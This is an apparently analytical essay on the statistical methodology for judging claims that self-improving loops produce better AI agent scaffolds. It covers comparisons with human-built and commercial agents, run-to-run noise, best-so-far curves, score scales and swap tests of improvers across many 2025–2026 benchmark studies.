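*Evo-Bench* gives each of nine models up to 48 hours to improve a scaffold, then tests the result on 448 held-out tasks. Every scaffold runs on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so differences in score cannot come from the model attempting the tasks. The human-built baseline uses the MiroFlow scaffold for search tasks, Stirrup for office work and the Claw-Eval project's own scaffold for general tasks.

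| Scaffold | Search | Office | General | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seed | 11.7 | 38.4 | 48.4 | 29.7 |
| Human-built, one per domain | 46.7 | 43.9 | 56.3 | 47.5 |
| Evolved by GPT-5.6 Sol | 44.5 | 41.6 | 59.4 | 46.3 |
| Evolved by Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.5 | 39.7 | 56.3 | 45.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed 16.6 points of a 17.8-point gap. About 13 of those points came from search, where the seed had only a shell and a tool for submitting answers. Much of that gain came from adding tools to search the web and read pages, which any engineer building a search agent would include. On office tasks, where the seed was not missing anything so obvious, GPT-5.6 Sol closed 3.2 points of a 5.5-point gap and Opus 4.8 closed 1.3.

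The paper calls its result on the general tasks a milestone because evolved scaffolds beat the human-built one. The scores correspond to 38 of 64 tasks solved by the evolved scaffolds and 36 by the human-built one. Each experiment ran once, so a two-task lead is weak evidence that the evolved scaffolds are better.

If the scaffolds get different results on 15% of tasks, the data rule out a deficit of more than about 4.5 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. A 5-point margin would be reasonable against a 17.8-point lead, so there is a fair case for parity within that margin. However, the choice of tasks may favour evolved scaffolds somewhat, because the benchmark's designers kept only tasks whose scores rose with the overall quality of 12 model-evolved scaffolds. A task that all 12 failed would have been dropped, even if a human-built scaffold would have solved it.

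### Which humans, and how much effort

"Human engineering" can mean one product, the work of a typical team, or the best that engineers could do with a given budget. These experiments have compared a self-improving agent only with products, one in each experiment except *Evo-Bench*, which used three.

An agent that matches one human-built agent may not match another. *Terminal Agents* (2026) ran SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent and OpenHands on the same tasks with the same models. On SWE-bench Lite, SWE-agent and OpenHands differed significantly with both models tested, so an agent that matched one would not match the other. But products can also score nearly the same. In archived SWE-bench results from the testing company Vals AI, GPT 5.5 scored 76.4% with OpenAI's Codex and 76.2% with Factory's agent.

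A claim about typical teams would need a sample of teams. The closest thing to one is the leaderboard data that Liu, Liu and colleagues collected. In that data, nine scaffolds around Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved between 33.6% and 63.4% of SWE-bench Verified. OpenHands solved 53%, about 10 points below the top, so the DGM's final agent might be as good as many teams' work with that model and still be well short of the best. But the entries are not a random sample, because teams with poor results often don't submit them.

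A comparison of budgets is the most useful kind to someone deciding whether to pay for a self-improvement run or for engineers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the DGM's $22,000 may compare well with the salaries of specialist developers, but they give no figure for the labour that went into OpenHands or Aider. AIDE²'s comparison of eight days with two years of engineering is not decisive, because the eight-day run started from a design that engineers had already worked out and used their production agent to improve it.

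A direct test would give engineers the loop's seed, model and selection tasks, and the same total budget for wages and computing, then score both resulting agents on new tasks. It would need several teams because one team's score could be unusually high or low, given that scores for the nine leaderboard scaffolds span about 30 points.

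## A gain over the best available agent

An agent that matches one human-built rival may still perform worse than others. The best-agent claim, U(f) > U(r) for every r in R, rules this out only for the rivals in R. "Best available" is therefore undefined until someone states which agents are in R, on what date, with which models and at what cost.

### How the comparison set changes the verdict

HGM's larger run shows how much the gain depends on R. Its final agent solved 61.4% of SWE-bench Verified. Wang and colleagues compared that score with the public leaderboard in October 2025. A month later, *Live-SWE-agent* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported results for a new competing agent.

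| Comparison set | Place of HGM's agent |
|---|---|
| Human-built leaderboard agents on GPT-5 mini, October 2025 | First |
| All checked leaderboard entries, any model, October 2025 | In the top ten |
| Agents on GPT-5 mini, November 2025 | Behind Live-SWE-agent (63.0%) |
| Agents on any model, November 2025 | Far behind Live-SWE-agent on Gemini 3 Pro (77.4%) |

A cost limit could change the ranking of agents again. Wang and colleagues point out that some of the competing agents use models that can cost five times as much as GPT-5 mini.

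The result of the comparison also depends on the rule for admitting rivals to R. In *Meta-Harness*, Lee, Nair and colleagues (2026) used a loop to find a scaffold that solved 76.4% of the command-line benchmark TerminalBench-2 with Claude Opus 4.6. One agent on the leaderboard, ForgeCode, scored higher, at 81.8%, but Lee and colleagues could not reproduce that result from its public code. Their scaffold ranks second if R includes every published score and first if R excludes ForgeCode.

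### Better scaffolds and better systems

Scaffolds should be compared using the same model, but when the claim is about whole systems, each agent can use the model that suits it best. Live-SWE-agent's results support both kinds of claim, one more strongly than the other.

Live-SWE-agent starts from the shell-only mini-SWE-agent, which has about 100 lines of code. While working on a task, the model can write its own tools, and after every step it receives a reminder to consider whether a new one would help. For one task, it wrote a program to read a specialized format for library records. Nothing, including the tools, carries over from one task to the next, so there are no selection tasks.

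| Model | mini-SWE-agent (%) | Live-SWE-agent (%) | Gain (points) | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 59.8 | 63.0 | 3.2 | $0.04 → $0.05 |
| GPT-5 | 65.0 | 68.4 | 3.4 | $0.28 → $0.27 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 70.6 | 75.4 | 4.8 | $0.56 → $0.68 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.2 | 77.4 | 3.2 | $0.46 → $0.48 |

These gains are over the starting scaffold. Xia and colleagues reused published scores for mini-SWE-agent instead of rerunning it. Given the run-to-run noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, a single gain of 3 points could be luck, but luck is a much less plausible explanation for four gains averaging 3.7 points.

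The 77.4% score measures a whole system, agent and model together. Xia and colleagues report that it was higher than the score of every agent on the leaderboard, including commercial ones, though their detailed comparison covers only agents that make a single attempt per task. The model accounts for most of the result. Switching mini-SWE-agent from GPT-5 mini to Gemini 3 Pro adds 14.4 points, while replacing mini-SWE-agent with Live-SWE-agent on Gemini 3 Pro adds 3.2.

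A claim about scaffolds should also specify the model. In a test on 50 tasks, GPT-5 nano scored 44% with mini-SWE-agent but 14% with Live-SWE-agent, because it often got stuck in a loop while trying to make tools. Claude 4.5 Sonnet gained 14 points on the same test, about three times its gain on all 500 tasks, so small subsets can also exaggerate a scaffold's advantage.

On SWE-Bench Pro, Xia and colleagues compared their agent, Live-SWE-agent, with SWE-agent, an outside agent that led the public leaderboard with Claude 4.5 Sonnet. With the same model, Live-SWE-agent solved 45.8% of 731 tasks and SWE-agent solved 43.6%, a difference of 16 tasks. If exactly one of the two agents succeeds on 15% of tasks, this lead is about 1.5 standard errors, which suggests that Live-SWE-agent is better but is not enough to establish it.

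With GPT-5 mini, the shell-only seed in HGM's larger run scored 6.6 points below mini-SWE-agent, a very simple public agent. Most of HGM's 8.2-point gain therefore only closed that gap. The comparison is rough because the two agents ran under different limits.

### Beating every rival in the set

The best-agent claim requires the final agent to pass a separate test against each rival. Suppose each test has a 5% false-positive rate. If the claim is false, at least one rival is as good as the final agent or better, and the final agent passes the test against that rival at most 5% of the time. Having to pass the other tests too can't raise that rate, so the experimenter doesn't need the stricter threshold that statisticians use when one success out of many would be enough.

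Requiring the final agent to beat every rival makes true claims harder to establish. For example, a final agent might be enough better than five equally strong rivals to pass the test against any one of them 80% of the time. If all the scores are equally noisy, it would pass all five tests only about 51% of the time.

Comparing the final agent only with the published top score can mislead, because the winner's curse tends to inflate that score. If ten agents all truly solve 60% of tasks and their scores have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the top score will be about 62.3% on average. A final agent that truly solves 61% is better than all ten but would appear worse. The final agent's own score may be too high for the same reason. These two errors bias the comparison in opposite directions, but there is no reason to expect them to cancel.

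It is safer to rerun the final agent and several leading rivals on tasks that none of them has used. Several rivals are needed because the one that is truly best may have come third through bad luck.

Repeated runs of open agents can be cheap. HGM's agent leads mini-SWE-agent by 1.6 points, or eight tasks in 500. By Bjarnason and colleagues' figures, reliably detecting a lead that small would take about 14 runs of each agent. At $0.04 per task, the 14 runs of mini-SWE-agent would cost about $280. But more runs would not correct for overfitting to the leaderboard's tasks.

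### Commercial agents as rivals

Zhang and colleagues wrote that the DGM still fell short of the best closed-source agents on SWE-bench, which often rely on elaborate techniques built by expert teams. They left open whether a longer run would overtake those agents. The comparison is between whole systems, so part of the gap may come from the models rather than the DGM's scaffold.

A later experiment removed the difference in models. Xu (2026), in *Multi-Task Self-Evolving Harnesses with the Agent as Its Own Optimizer*, started from a 49-line scaffold and had each of four models rewrite it over five rounds. Xu then compared the rewritten scaffolds with OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, which ran the same models, on held-out tasks from five benchmarks.

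| Model | Commercial scaffold (%) | Evolved scaffold (%) | Difference and 95% interval (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | Claude Code, 58.9 | 59.0 | +0.1 (−3.8 to 4.1) |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Codex, 59.6 | 60.6 | +1.1 (−2.1 to 4.5) |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Claude Code, 54.3 | 55.1 | +0.8 (−3.1 to 4.6) |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | Codex, 54.8 | 37.2 | −17.5 (−22.5 to −12.6) |

The evolved scaffold did slightly better than the commercial one for three models, but none of the differences is distinguishable from zero. This is reasonable evidence that evolved scaffolds can come close to commercial ones, but no evidence that they are better. GPT-5.6 Luna's evolved scaffold did much worse, mainly because the model added a routine that shortened long conversations and sometimes deleted the user's requests.

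The averages also combine very different results on individual benchmarks. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the evolved scaffolds beat Codex by 6.5 points on command-line tasks and trailed it by 10.3 points on GAIA2, where agents handle requests in simulated phone apps. On five other benchmarks not used in the evolution, the evolved scaffold averaged 70.9 and Codex 71.2.

A comparison has to name the resource on which the agents are matched, because agents that use similar numbers of tokens can still differ greatly in price. In Xu's cost figures, three runs with GPT-5.6 Sol ended with nearly equal scores and used similar numbers of input tokens, but one cost $203 and the others cost $650 and $624. The scaffolds in the two expensive runs changed earlier parts of the conversation before every call, so they lost most of the discount that providers give for repeated text.

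### Starting from the strongest agent

If a loop starts from the strongest agent in R, the seed claim and the best-agent claim become the same claim:

U(f) > U(s) ≥ U(r) for every r in R

A gain over the best available agent has to come from something that no available agent could already do as well, whereas a gain over a weak seed can come from repairing faults that better agents never had. A failure to beat the best agent is harder to interpret, because the tasks may leave little room for improvement or the search may have been too short.

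Lee and colleagues came close to running this test. They started from two strong open agents, Terminus 2 and Terminus-KIRA, which solve 62.9% and 74.7% of TerminalBench-2 with Claude Opus 4.6. In each round, Claude Code could read the code, scores and full logs of every earlier candidate before writing new ones. The resulting scaffold solved 76.4%, which is 1.7 points more than Terminus-KIRA, or about one and a half of the 89 tasks. With Claude Haiku 4.5 it solved 37.6%, compared with 33.7% for Terminus-KIRA and 35.5% for Goose, the next-best agent.

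The search used all 89 tasks for selection. Lee and colleagues argue that the benchmark is too small and expensive to split, and that engineers tune their agents on it too. They also checked the scaffolds for text copied from particular tasks. This defence is fair if the aim is to find a good scaffold for these 89 tasks. But luck in selection could account for a 1.7-point lead. At the noise level that Bjarnason and colleagues measured, a single run on 89 tasks has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and a typical search evaluated about 60 candidates.

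Their text-classification experiment is better evidence because its test set was held out. The scaffold selects the labelled examples and notes that the model sees before it classifies a new text. The search began with several existing scaffolds, including ACE and MCE, the strongest hand-designed ones in the comparison. With the same model, the final scaffold averaged 48.6% on three datasets, against 40.9% for ACE and 40.0% for MCE, and used less than a quarter as much context as ACE. About two-thirds of the lead over ACE came from one dataset of criminal charges. Its lead over ACE was smaller on nine other datasets, 73.1% to 70.2%. So a loop can improve on the best scaffold in a stated set, at least on this narrow kind of task.

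In a mathematics experiment from the same paper, the size of the gain depended on the baseline. The discovered scaffold, which retrieves solved problems for the model to consult, scored 4.7 points higher on average than the model did without retrieval. It beat the best standard retrieval method by only 0.7 points.

*HarnessOpt-Bench* tested the effect of starting strength directly, with 45 runs from each of three starting scaffolds on two benchmarks. Converted into average percentages of tasks solved, the results are:

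| Benchmark | Weakest start | Middle start | Strongest start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA (questions for general assistants) | 0 → 31.0 | 47.5 → 56.1 | 59.6 → 60.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 0 → 30.9 | 24.1 → 34.1 | 38.0 → 39.2 |

The loops improved weaker agents much more than the strongest ones, though the strongest starting agents still produced the best final agents. On both benchmarks, runs that started from weaker agents ended, on average, below the strongest agent's starting score.

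Even the strongest starting agent on Terminal-Bench was weaker than the best agent available. Five existing agents also ran unmodified on the benchmark's tasks, and the best, OpenCode, solved 60.7%. The table below compares the best existing agent on each benchmark with the best average result from the 15 combinations of model and coding tool that did the optimizing.

| Benchmark | Main starting scaffold (%) | Best existing agent (%) | Best optimized result (%) |
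|---|---|---|---|
| OfficeQA (enterprise documents) | 34.1 | 73.4 | 78 |
| BrowseComp-Plus (research questions) | 46.2 | 70.1 | 76 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 24.1 | 60.7 | 45 |
| GAIA | 0.0 | 50.8 | 45 |

On average, all 15 combinations beat the starting scaffold on all four benchmarks. The best combination beat the best existing agent on only two, and those leads are probably slightly inflated because each comes from the highest of 15 averages.

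### Rivals that researchers cannot rerun

When the strongest rivals are private or too expensive to run, researchers have reason to narrow the best-agent claim to one they can test. For example, an ordinary laboratory can check whether an agent is the "best of the open agents available on 1 October, with this model and at under $1 per task". Published scores for other agents can appear beside the result, but those agents don't count as rivals that the final agent has beaten.

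Comparing against commercial agents is sometimes affordable. Xu's whole study, including the comparisons with Codex and Claude Code, cost about $11,000, half the price of one DGM run on SWE-bench.

Narrowing the set lets an experimenter who has seen the results choose one in which the final agent happens to win. Fixing the selection rule in advance prevents this. The rule could be to rerun the five highest-scoring agents that anyone can run within a given budget.

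### The strongest agents in autumn 2026

The date in the claim matters because scores go out of date quickly. Live-SWE-agent's 45.8% was the best reported result on SWE-Bench Pro in November 2025. In 2026, two of the models that Dan and colleagues tested solved nearly all the tasks in a repaired version. The results aren't strictly comparable because of the repairs, but a 2-point lead over the best agent of 2025 is little evidence of a lead over the best agent a year later.

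Recent sources also differ on which system is strongest. In early September, Marie (2026) noted in *The Era of Agentic Benchmaxxing* that, on published scores alone, Meta's Muse Spark 1.3 would be the best model for agentic coding, ahead of GPT-6 and far ahead of Anthropic's Fable 5.1. Marie doubted that conclusion because developers had disclosed so little about their scaffolds, prompts and methods. That same month, Fable 5.1 with Claude Code came first on Real-SWE, a benchmark built from private company code (Specific Labs, *Introducing Real-SWE*, 2026). It succeeded in 38.8% of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra came second. The benchmark has only ten tasks, so a different ten could easily change the order.

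By late November, newer models had taken the lead. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) tested models on 206 tasks from eleven fields, including chip design, law and software engineering. They ranked GPT-6.2 Astra first overall but judged it bad at software engineering, and described Fable 5.2 as smart but expensive. The best system for a coding team may therefore not be the one ranked first overall.

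The best available agent may also not be good enough. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organization Epoch AI. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities, but none of the six models met Epoch's standard for its employees.

### Weak baselines in other fields

*Improvements That Don't Add Up* (Armstrong, Moffat and colleagues, 2009) shows what can happen when a field measures its gains mainly against weak baselines. It collected results on search engines that papers at two leading conferences had reported on shared test collections between 1998 and 2008. Dozens of experiments reported improvements, and many called them statistically significant. But the baselines often scored below the median system from TREC, the public evaluation that had created the collections, and only a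 handful of experiments beat the best automatic TREC system. The paper found little evidence that this kind of search had improved over the decade, even though each experiment's gain over its own baseline could be real.

*Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning for fluid-related partial differential equations* (McGreivy and Hakim, 2024) describes a similar problem. McGreivy and Hakim reviewed 76 papers that claimed to outperform a standard numerical method, usually by solving the equations faster. Of these, 60 (79%) used a weak baseline. A machine-learning solver that is faster than a weak baseline may still be slower than a good numerical method. McGreivy and Hakim recommend comparing against an efficient numerical method, at equal accuracy or equal running time.

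These cases do not show that research on self-improving agents has stalled in the same way. Public leaderboards make strong agents easy to find, which should make it easier to compare new agents with them. But the TREC scores were public too, and Armstrong and colleagues found that researchers rarely compared their results with those scores.

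## Improvement that continues over rounds and recurs across runs

Comparisons with a seed or a rival use only the agent at the end of a run. Papers also make claims about the run itself, often that its improvement was "sustained". This can mean either that scores rose from one kept version to the next (accumulation) or that a fresh run also produced gains (repeatability).

To show that improvements accumulate, an experimenter scores the kept versions on the same held-out tasks. A single drop in score doesn't refute accumulation, because with the noise that Bjarnason and colleagues measured on 500 tasks, a version that is truly 2 points better than its predecessor will score lower about one time in six. Testing for an upward trend therefore makes more sense than requiring every score to rise.

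Showing that improvement is repeatable requires at least two full runs from the same seed agent, with held-out scores for each final agent. Chen and colleagues also require a stated target, such as the average gain or the share of runs that show any gain. Testing one final agent many times measures that agent more precisely but does not show what another run would produce.

Two runs are the bare minimum for showing that improvement recurs. If they gain 25 and 31 points, the 95% interval for the loop's average gain runs from −10 to 66 points, because two results give so little information about how much the gain varies between runs. A third run that gains 28 points narrows the interval to between 20.5 and 35.5 points.

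### Why a best-so-far curve shows neither

Because a plot of the best score so far can never fall, it hides any round in which a new version does worse.

In *ECG-RSI*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained a model over three rounds to read electrocardiograms. Their system changes the model's weights rather than an agent's scaffold, but the same logic applies. After each round, they tested the model on seven benchmarks that played no part in the training choices. In one comparison run, the average score went from 30.2 to 39.7, then 43.3, then 41.5. A best-so-far curve would end at 43.3 and hide the fall in the last round.

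Selection noise alone also makes the curve rise, so even a steady climb doesn't show that improvements accumulate over rounds. The curve also doesn't show that the improvement recurs across runs, because it covers only one run.

### AIDE²'s seven rewrites

The main AIDE² run accepted rewrites at steps 2, 6, 28, 39, 47, 63 and 85, which Srikanth and colleagues call a sustained trend. They also report that two further runs accepted two and four rewrites, respectively.

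The number of accepted proposals is weak evidence of whether a loop made progress or was lucky. Chen and colleagues calculate that a loop with 99 useless proposals accepts 4.2 of them on average, and by the same reasoning about 11% of such loops would accept seven or more. The three AIDE² runs accepted 4.3 on average. Their rewrites may still have been useful, because many real proposals are worse than the current agent and so are less likely to be accepted by luck.

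Held-out scores can show whether improvement continues over rounds. Srikanth and colleagues tested the seed agent, the final agent, and the agent from step 47, which had five of the seven rewrites. The table gives the changes in score between them, with one standard error.

| Benchmark | Seed to step 47 | Step 47 to final |
|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench | +177 ± 42 | +77 ± 28 |
| MLE-Bench | +0.052 ± 0.008 | −0.008 ± 0.012 |
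| WeatherBench 2 | +0.536 ± 0.205 | −0.005 ± 0.006 |
| FML-Bench | +4.7 ± 1.5 | +0.2 ± 1.6 |

The agent had improved on all four benchmarks by step 47. After that, only ALE-Bench showed a clear gain. The mid-run agent beat the final one on MLE-Bench and WeatherBench 2, though by less than one standard error. On WeatherBench 2 there may have been few improvements left to find, since both agents arrived at the same family of changes in every run.

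So there is good evidence that the gains continued past the midpoint on programming-contest problems, but no evidence that they did elsewhere. The scores also don't show how the earlier gain built up, because they would be the same if one of the first five rewrites had produced all of it.

The evidence for repeatability is weaker. Srikanth and colleagues report no held-out scores for the two further runs, and the run they analyse in detail had the most acceptances, so a typical run may do less well. Their later test of improvers adds a little evidence. Three of its runs restarted from the step-47 agent with the original improver and continued for 50 steps, in effect repeating the second half of the main run. They ended at an average of 0.782, close to the main run's 0.778, but these are all selection scores, which are inflated by luck.

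### Runs whose later rounds added less

In the main ECG-RSI run, the average score over the seven benchmarks rose from 30.15 to 46.61, with gains of 13.07, 3.01 and 0.38 points in the three rounds. Each round added 10,000 new training questions. The final gain is well within the noise, since the score after the first round had a standard deviation of 1.40, and four of the seven benchmark scores fell in the third round. Improvement therefore accumulated over two rounds and may have stopped in the third.

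The developers would not have seen this from the 3,000 questions they used to diagnose the model's weaknesses. Errors on those questions fell from 1,189 to 983, then to 803 and then to 640, which looks like nearly steady progress.

*The Trinity* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) evolved scaffolds for Claude Opus 5 over four iterations. On 16 benchmarks not used in the evolution, the average score rose from 42.1 to 64.1. The first iteration added 15.6 points, and the other three added a total of 6.4.

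That drop was probably less steep than it looks, because the starting score comes from an agent without notes, while the evolved agents had five practice trials on the benchmark before each test and kept notes from them. On a slightly larger set of unseen benchmarks, notes alone raised the starting scaffold's score from 37.5 to 48.7, and the first iteration's scaffold with notes reached 53.5. The evolved scaffold therefore added about 5 points in the first iteration, compared with about 2 in each later one. The gains still shrank, but much less abruptly, and the average kept rising on benchmarks not used to evolve the scaffold.

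*RSI-Forge* (2026), which turns research papers into tasks for agents, shows a similar pattern over three working sessions. It reports that its three stronger models made most of their progress in the first session. In 84% of the 120 environments, at least one of the four models improved further after that. This does not show that any one model usually keeps improving, because four models that each improved independently in only 37% of environments would produce the same figure.

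Early gains may be larger because the agent finds the obvious faults first. Whatever the reason, a large first gain followed by small ones is weak evidence that the run would have kept improving.

### Searches that continued past their best score

In *RSIBench-Data* (Meng, Du and colleagues, 2026), four agents each tried to improve a separate, fixed model on six benchmarks by designing its training data. Every attempt trained the original model afresh, and the agent used the result to plan the next attempt. Of the 24 searches, 23 continued after reaching their best score. Of these, 18 (78.26%) ended with a lower-scoring attempt and the other five matched their best.

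This is less bad than it sounds. A search can't end above its own best score, because a higher final score would become the best. Even a slowly improving search would often end below an earlier lucky result. The agents could also submit an earlier attempt, so a poor last attempt didn't necessarily harm the final product.

A later attempt beat the first in 14 of the 24 searches, which Meng and colleagues present as evidence that feedback can help. But this count gives no sign that the attempts were improving overall. If all k attempts in a search are equally good and there are no ties, one of the later ones will beat the first with probability 1 − 1/k. The searches had between 2 and 15 valid attempts, with a median of 4.5, so chance alone would produce at least 15 or 16 searches in which a later attempt beat the first. Ties would lower that number somewhat.

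Some individual searches made real progress. On AIME 2026, a mathematics competition, Claude Code with Sonnet 5 stayed below 15% for eight attempts, then jumped to 55% and peaked at 55.8%. When Meng and colleagues retested the chosen model on the same problems, it scored 49.2%, compared with 30% for the untrained model. This gain is far too large to be luck, but it came from one jump rather than steady accumulation.

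A fairer test of whether feedback helps would compare the average of early attempts with the average of late ones. Comparing every attempt with the maximum guarantees an unfavourable result.

### Ceilings and the choice of scale

Percentage scores cannot exceed 100%, so gains in points have to shrink eventually, even if the process behind them is as effective as ever. Whether a run appears to be slowing down depends on how one measures its gains. Consider an invented run that scores 50%, 70%, 84% and 93%:

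| Round | Gain in points | Share of failures removed | Odds of success multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% → 70% | 20 | 40% | 2.33 |
| 70% → 84% | 14 | 47% | 2.25 |
| 84% → 93% | 9 | 56% | 2.53 |

The odds are the number of solved tasks per unsolved task. The run's improvement is slowing down when measured in points, speeding up when measured by the share of remaining failures removed, and roughly steady when measured by odds. In a real case, the ECG-RSI feedback questions, the error rate fell by 6.9, 6.0 and 5.4 points in successive rounds. That is a slowdown in points, but the share of remaining errors removed rose from 17% to 18% to 20%.

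The right scale depends on the purpose. A user who has to check every failure by hand may care most about the share of failures removed, while one who is paid per solved task may care about points. Experimenters should therefore choose the scale before they see the results. This matters most for claims of compounding, because experimenters could otherwise pick the scale on which their run accelerates.

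A ceiling does not explain every slowdown. ECG-RSI's gains nearly stopped while its held-out average was still below 47, and its three rounds closed 19%, 5% and less than 1% of the remaining distance to 100. A ceiling could explain this only if the highest achievable score were far below 100, for example because many reference answers were wrong.

On a single benchmark, the choice of scale cannot turn a rise into a fall, because points, failures removed and odds all move in the same direction. Averages over several benchmarks are less safe. *RSIGym* (2026) scores a system by the average share of the available improvement that it achieves:

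(1/n) × Σ (s_b − s_b⁰) / (1 − s_b⁰)

where s_b⁰ and s_b are its starting and final scores on benchmark b, as fractions, and n is the number of benchmarks. Suppose an agent goes from 40% to 50% on one benchmark and from 98% to 94% on another. Its average score rises by 3 points, but this index is about −0.92, because the 4-point loss is twice the room that was left on the second benchmark.

*SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar measure and reports two cases of this problem. On one game, an agent's score fell from 0.903 to 0.728, which the measure converts to −179.4%. Another comparison started from a perfect 1.000 and has no value, since the formula would divide by zero. Reporting the raw scores alongside any such measure lets readers see when a starting score near the maximum has distorted it.

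### What reruns cost and what one run can support

Researchers usually justify doing only one run by its cost. The DGM's SWE-bench run took about two weeks and $22,000, so three runs would cost about $66,000 and take about six weeks if the team could not run them in parallel. Srikanth and colleagues also call the extra runs needed for a firm comparison of improvers prohibitively costly.

This is a reasonable defence for not showing that improvement recurs across runs, but a much weaker one for not showing that it continues over rounds, which can be tested without a rerun. At the DGM's cost per task, testing five saved versions of the agent on 200 held-out tasks would cost about $5,800, roughly a quarter of what the run cost.

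A team could also divide a fixed budget among several shorter runs. This would test whether short runs reliably produce gains, but not whether long runs do. For a loop that makes most of its progress early, as several of these did, shortening the runs would sacrifice little of the improvement.

A single run with good held-out scores still shows that the loop can produce a better agent. Those scores indicate how useful that agent is, regardless of what other runs would have produced, so they are enough for someone who only wants to use it. Running the loop on another project requires knowing how often it works, and one success in one run is compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate as low as 5%. Three successes in three runs raise that lower limit to 37%.

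## Better improvers and compounding improvement

A loop can produce gains over many rounds and runs with an improver that never changes. The two remaining claims are about the improver itself. Improver gain means that it gets better, and compounding means that it does so by growing amounts.

### Why a better agent may not be a better improver

Most loops keep agents that solve more tasks and rely on those agents also being better at improving agents. The DGM paper justifies this by noting that rewriting an agent is itself a programming task. But a SWE-bench task describes one fault, and a test suite determines whether the patch works, whereas an improver has to decide which change would help on tasks nobody has tried yet, and checking its answer can cost hundreds of dollars. In the DGM, a separate model, o1, chooses the change, so better coding helps only with writing it.

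An agent can also become a better improver without scoring higher on tasks. For example, a tool for reading the logs of earlier versions may help it write better revisions without helping it solve more SWE-bench tasks. In that case, a loop that selects agents by SWE-bench score would not favor those with the tool.

Wang and colleagues found that the scores that guide the DGM and SICA correlate only weakly with the best performance among an agent's descendants. The correlations range from 0.27 to 0.44, so the scores account for 7% to 19% of the variation in that performance. If both quantities follow a normal distribution, the higher-scoring of two random agents is the one whose best descendant performs better about 59% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

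Even this may overstate how far coding skill carries over to improving agents. Descendants inherit their ancestor's code, so a good agent can have good descendants simply because they start from good code. As noted earlier, noise in the scores has the opposite effect, making the carryover look smaller.

AIDE², by Srikanth and colleagues, selects agents using three families of tasks. One is closer to the improver's job, because the agent has to improve another agent's prompts, context management and feedback loops. This makes it more plausible that a high-scoring agent is also a good improver, but that still needs to be tested.

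### The identification problem

The obvious test is to check whether later rounds of a run gain more than earlier ones. It doesn't work, because the agent and the improver change together. Write x₁ and I₁ for the agent and improver in an early round, and x₂ and I₂ for those in a later round. As before, g(x, I) is the expected gain when improver I works on agent x with a fixed budget. Then

g(x₂, I₂) − g(x₁, I₁) = [g(x₂, I₂) − g(x₂, I₁)] + [g(x₂, I₁) − g(x₁, I₁)]

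The left bracket is the new improver's advantage over the old one on the same agent. The right bracket is how much easier the later agent is to improve. Both contain g(x₂, I₁), the gain the old improver would have made on the later agent, which an ordinary run never measures.

The two-state example from earlier, in which agents A and B both score zero, shows what is missing:

| | Early improver | Later improver |
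|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.1 | not measured |
| Agent B | not measured | 0.8 |

In the original example, the two improvers are equally good and B is easier to improve. But we would get the same two measurements if the later improver gained 0.8 from either agent and the early one gained 0.1 from either, and then the improver would explain the whole difference. Comparing only rounds that start from equal scores doesn't separate these cases, since A and B have the same score.

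Shrinking gains also don't show that an improver has stopped getting better, since the agent may have fewer faults left to fix.

Chen and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Suppose the agent's state, including any relevant history, completely determines which improver works on it. Then any data the loop produces could also have come from a world in which the choice of improver makes no difference, so running the loop for more rounds or rerunning it cannot determine whether the choice matters.

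Real loops involve some randomness, so two runs could in principle reach the same agent with different improvers. That would provide the missing comparison, but it must be rare when the agent is a long program. The DGM nearly meets the conditions of the proof, because each parent agent writes the edits to its own code.

### The swap test

A swap test measures the missing quantity directly. The experimenter copies one agent, gives one copy to the earlier improver and the other to the later improver, and allows both the same budget. Scoring the resulting agents on held-out tasks then gives an estimate of

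g(x, I₂) − g(x, I₁)

Apart from the improver, everything about the starting agents has to be identical, including their code, memory and stored solutions. Chen and colleagues also ask experimenters to say whether the result is for one starting agent or an average over several, because an improver may be good at fixing weak agents but poor at refining strong ones.

One of the oldest examples is the Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), a program that uses a language model to improve other programs. Zelikman and colleagues, who published it in 2024, ran STOP on itself and then tested the improver from each iteration on the same held-out tasks, starting from the same initial solutions. According to Chen and colleagues, the revised improver did better with GPT-4 but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral. One plausible explanation is that the weaker models could not follow the revised procedure reliably. Similarly,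 GPT-5 nano did worse when Live-SWE-agent prompted it to make its own tools. Researchers who claim to have a better improver should therefore name the model they used.

The clearest recent case is *MetaRSI / RSI2* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that can generate training data, edit an agent's scaffold and retrain its model. After each round, called a term, a further layer rewrites the system's instructions for choosing and making these changes. In the swap test, two runs started from the agent released after the first term and had the same budget, but one used the original instructions and the other used the rewritten ones. The agent gained 7.2 points with the rewritten instructions and 4.9 with the originals.

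The rewritten improver was ahead on all four benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Advantage (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 89 | 1.6 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 731 | 1.7 |
| GPQA-D-hard100 (science questions) | 100 | 2.6 |
| AIME 2025 and 2026 (mathematics) | 60 | 3.3 |

These are averages over five runs. If each task is as noisy as those Bjarnason and colleagues measured, the average advantage of 2.3 points has a standard error of about 1.1 points from scoring noise alone, which puts it about 2.2 standard errors from zero. The true uncertainty is probably larger, because the quality of the changes found may also vary between runs. The result is fairly good evidence that the rewritten improver is better from this starting point.

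The test also does not measure whether retraining made the model itself a better improver. Retraining could have this effect in MetaRSI because the model being improved fills every role in the loop, including improver. But both branches started from the same released agent, and so had the same model, which means the test isolates the effect of the rewritten instructions.

### AIDE²'s ignition test

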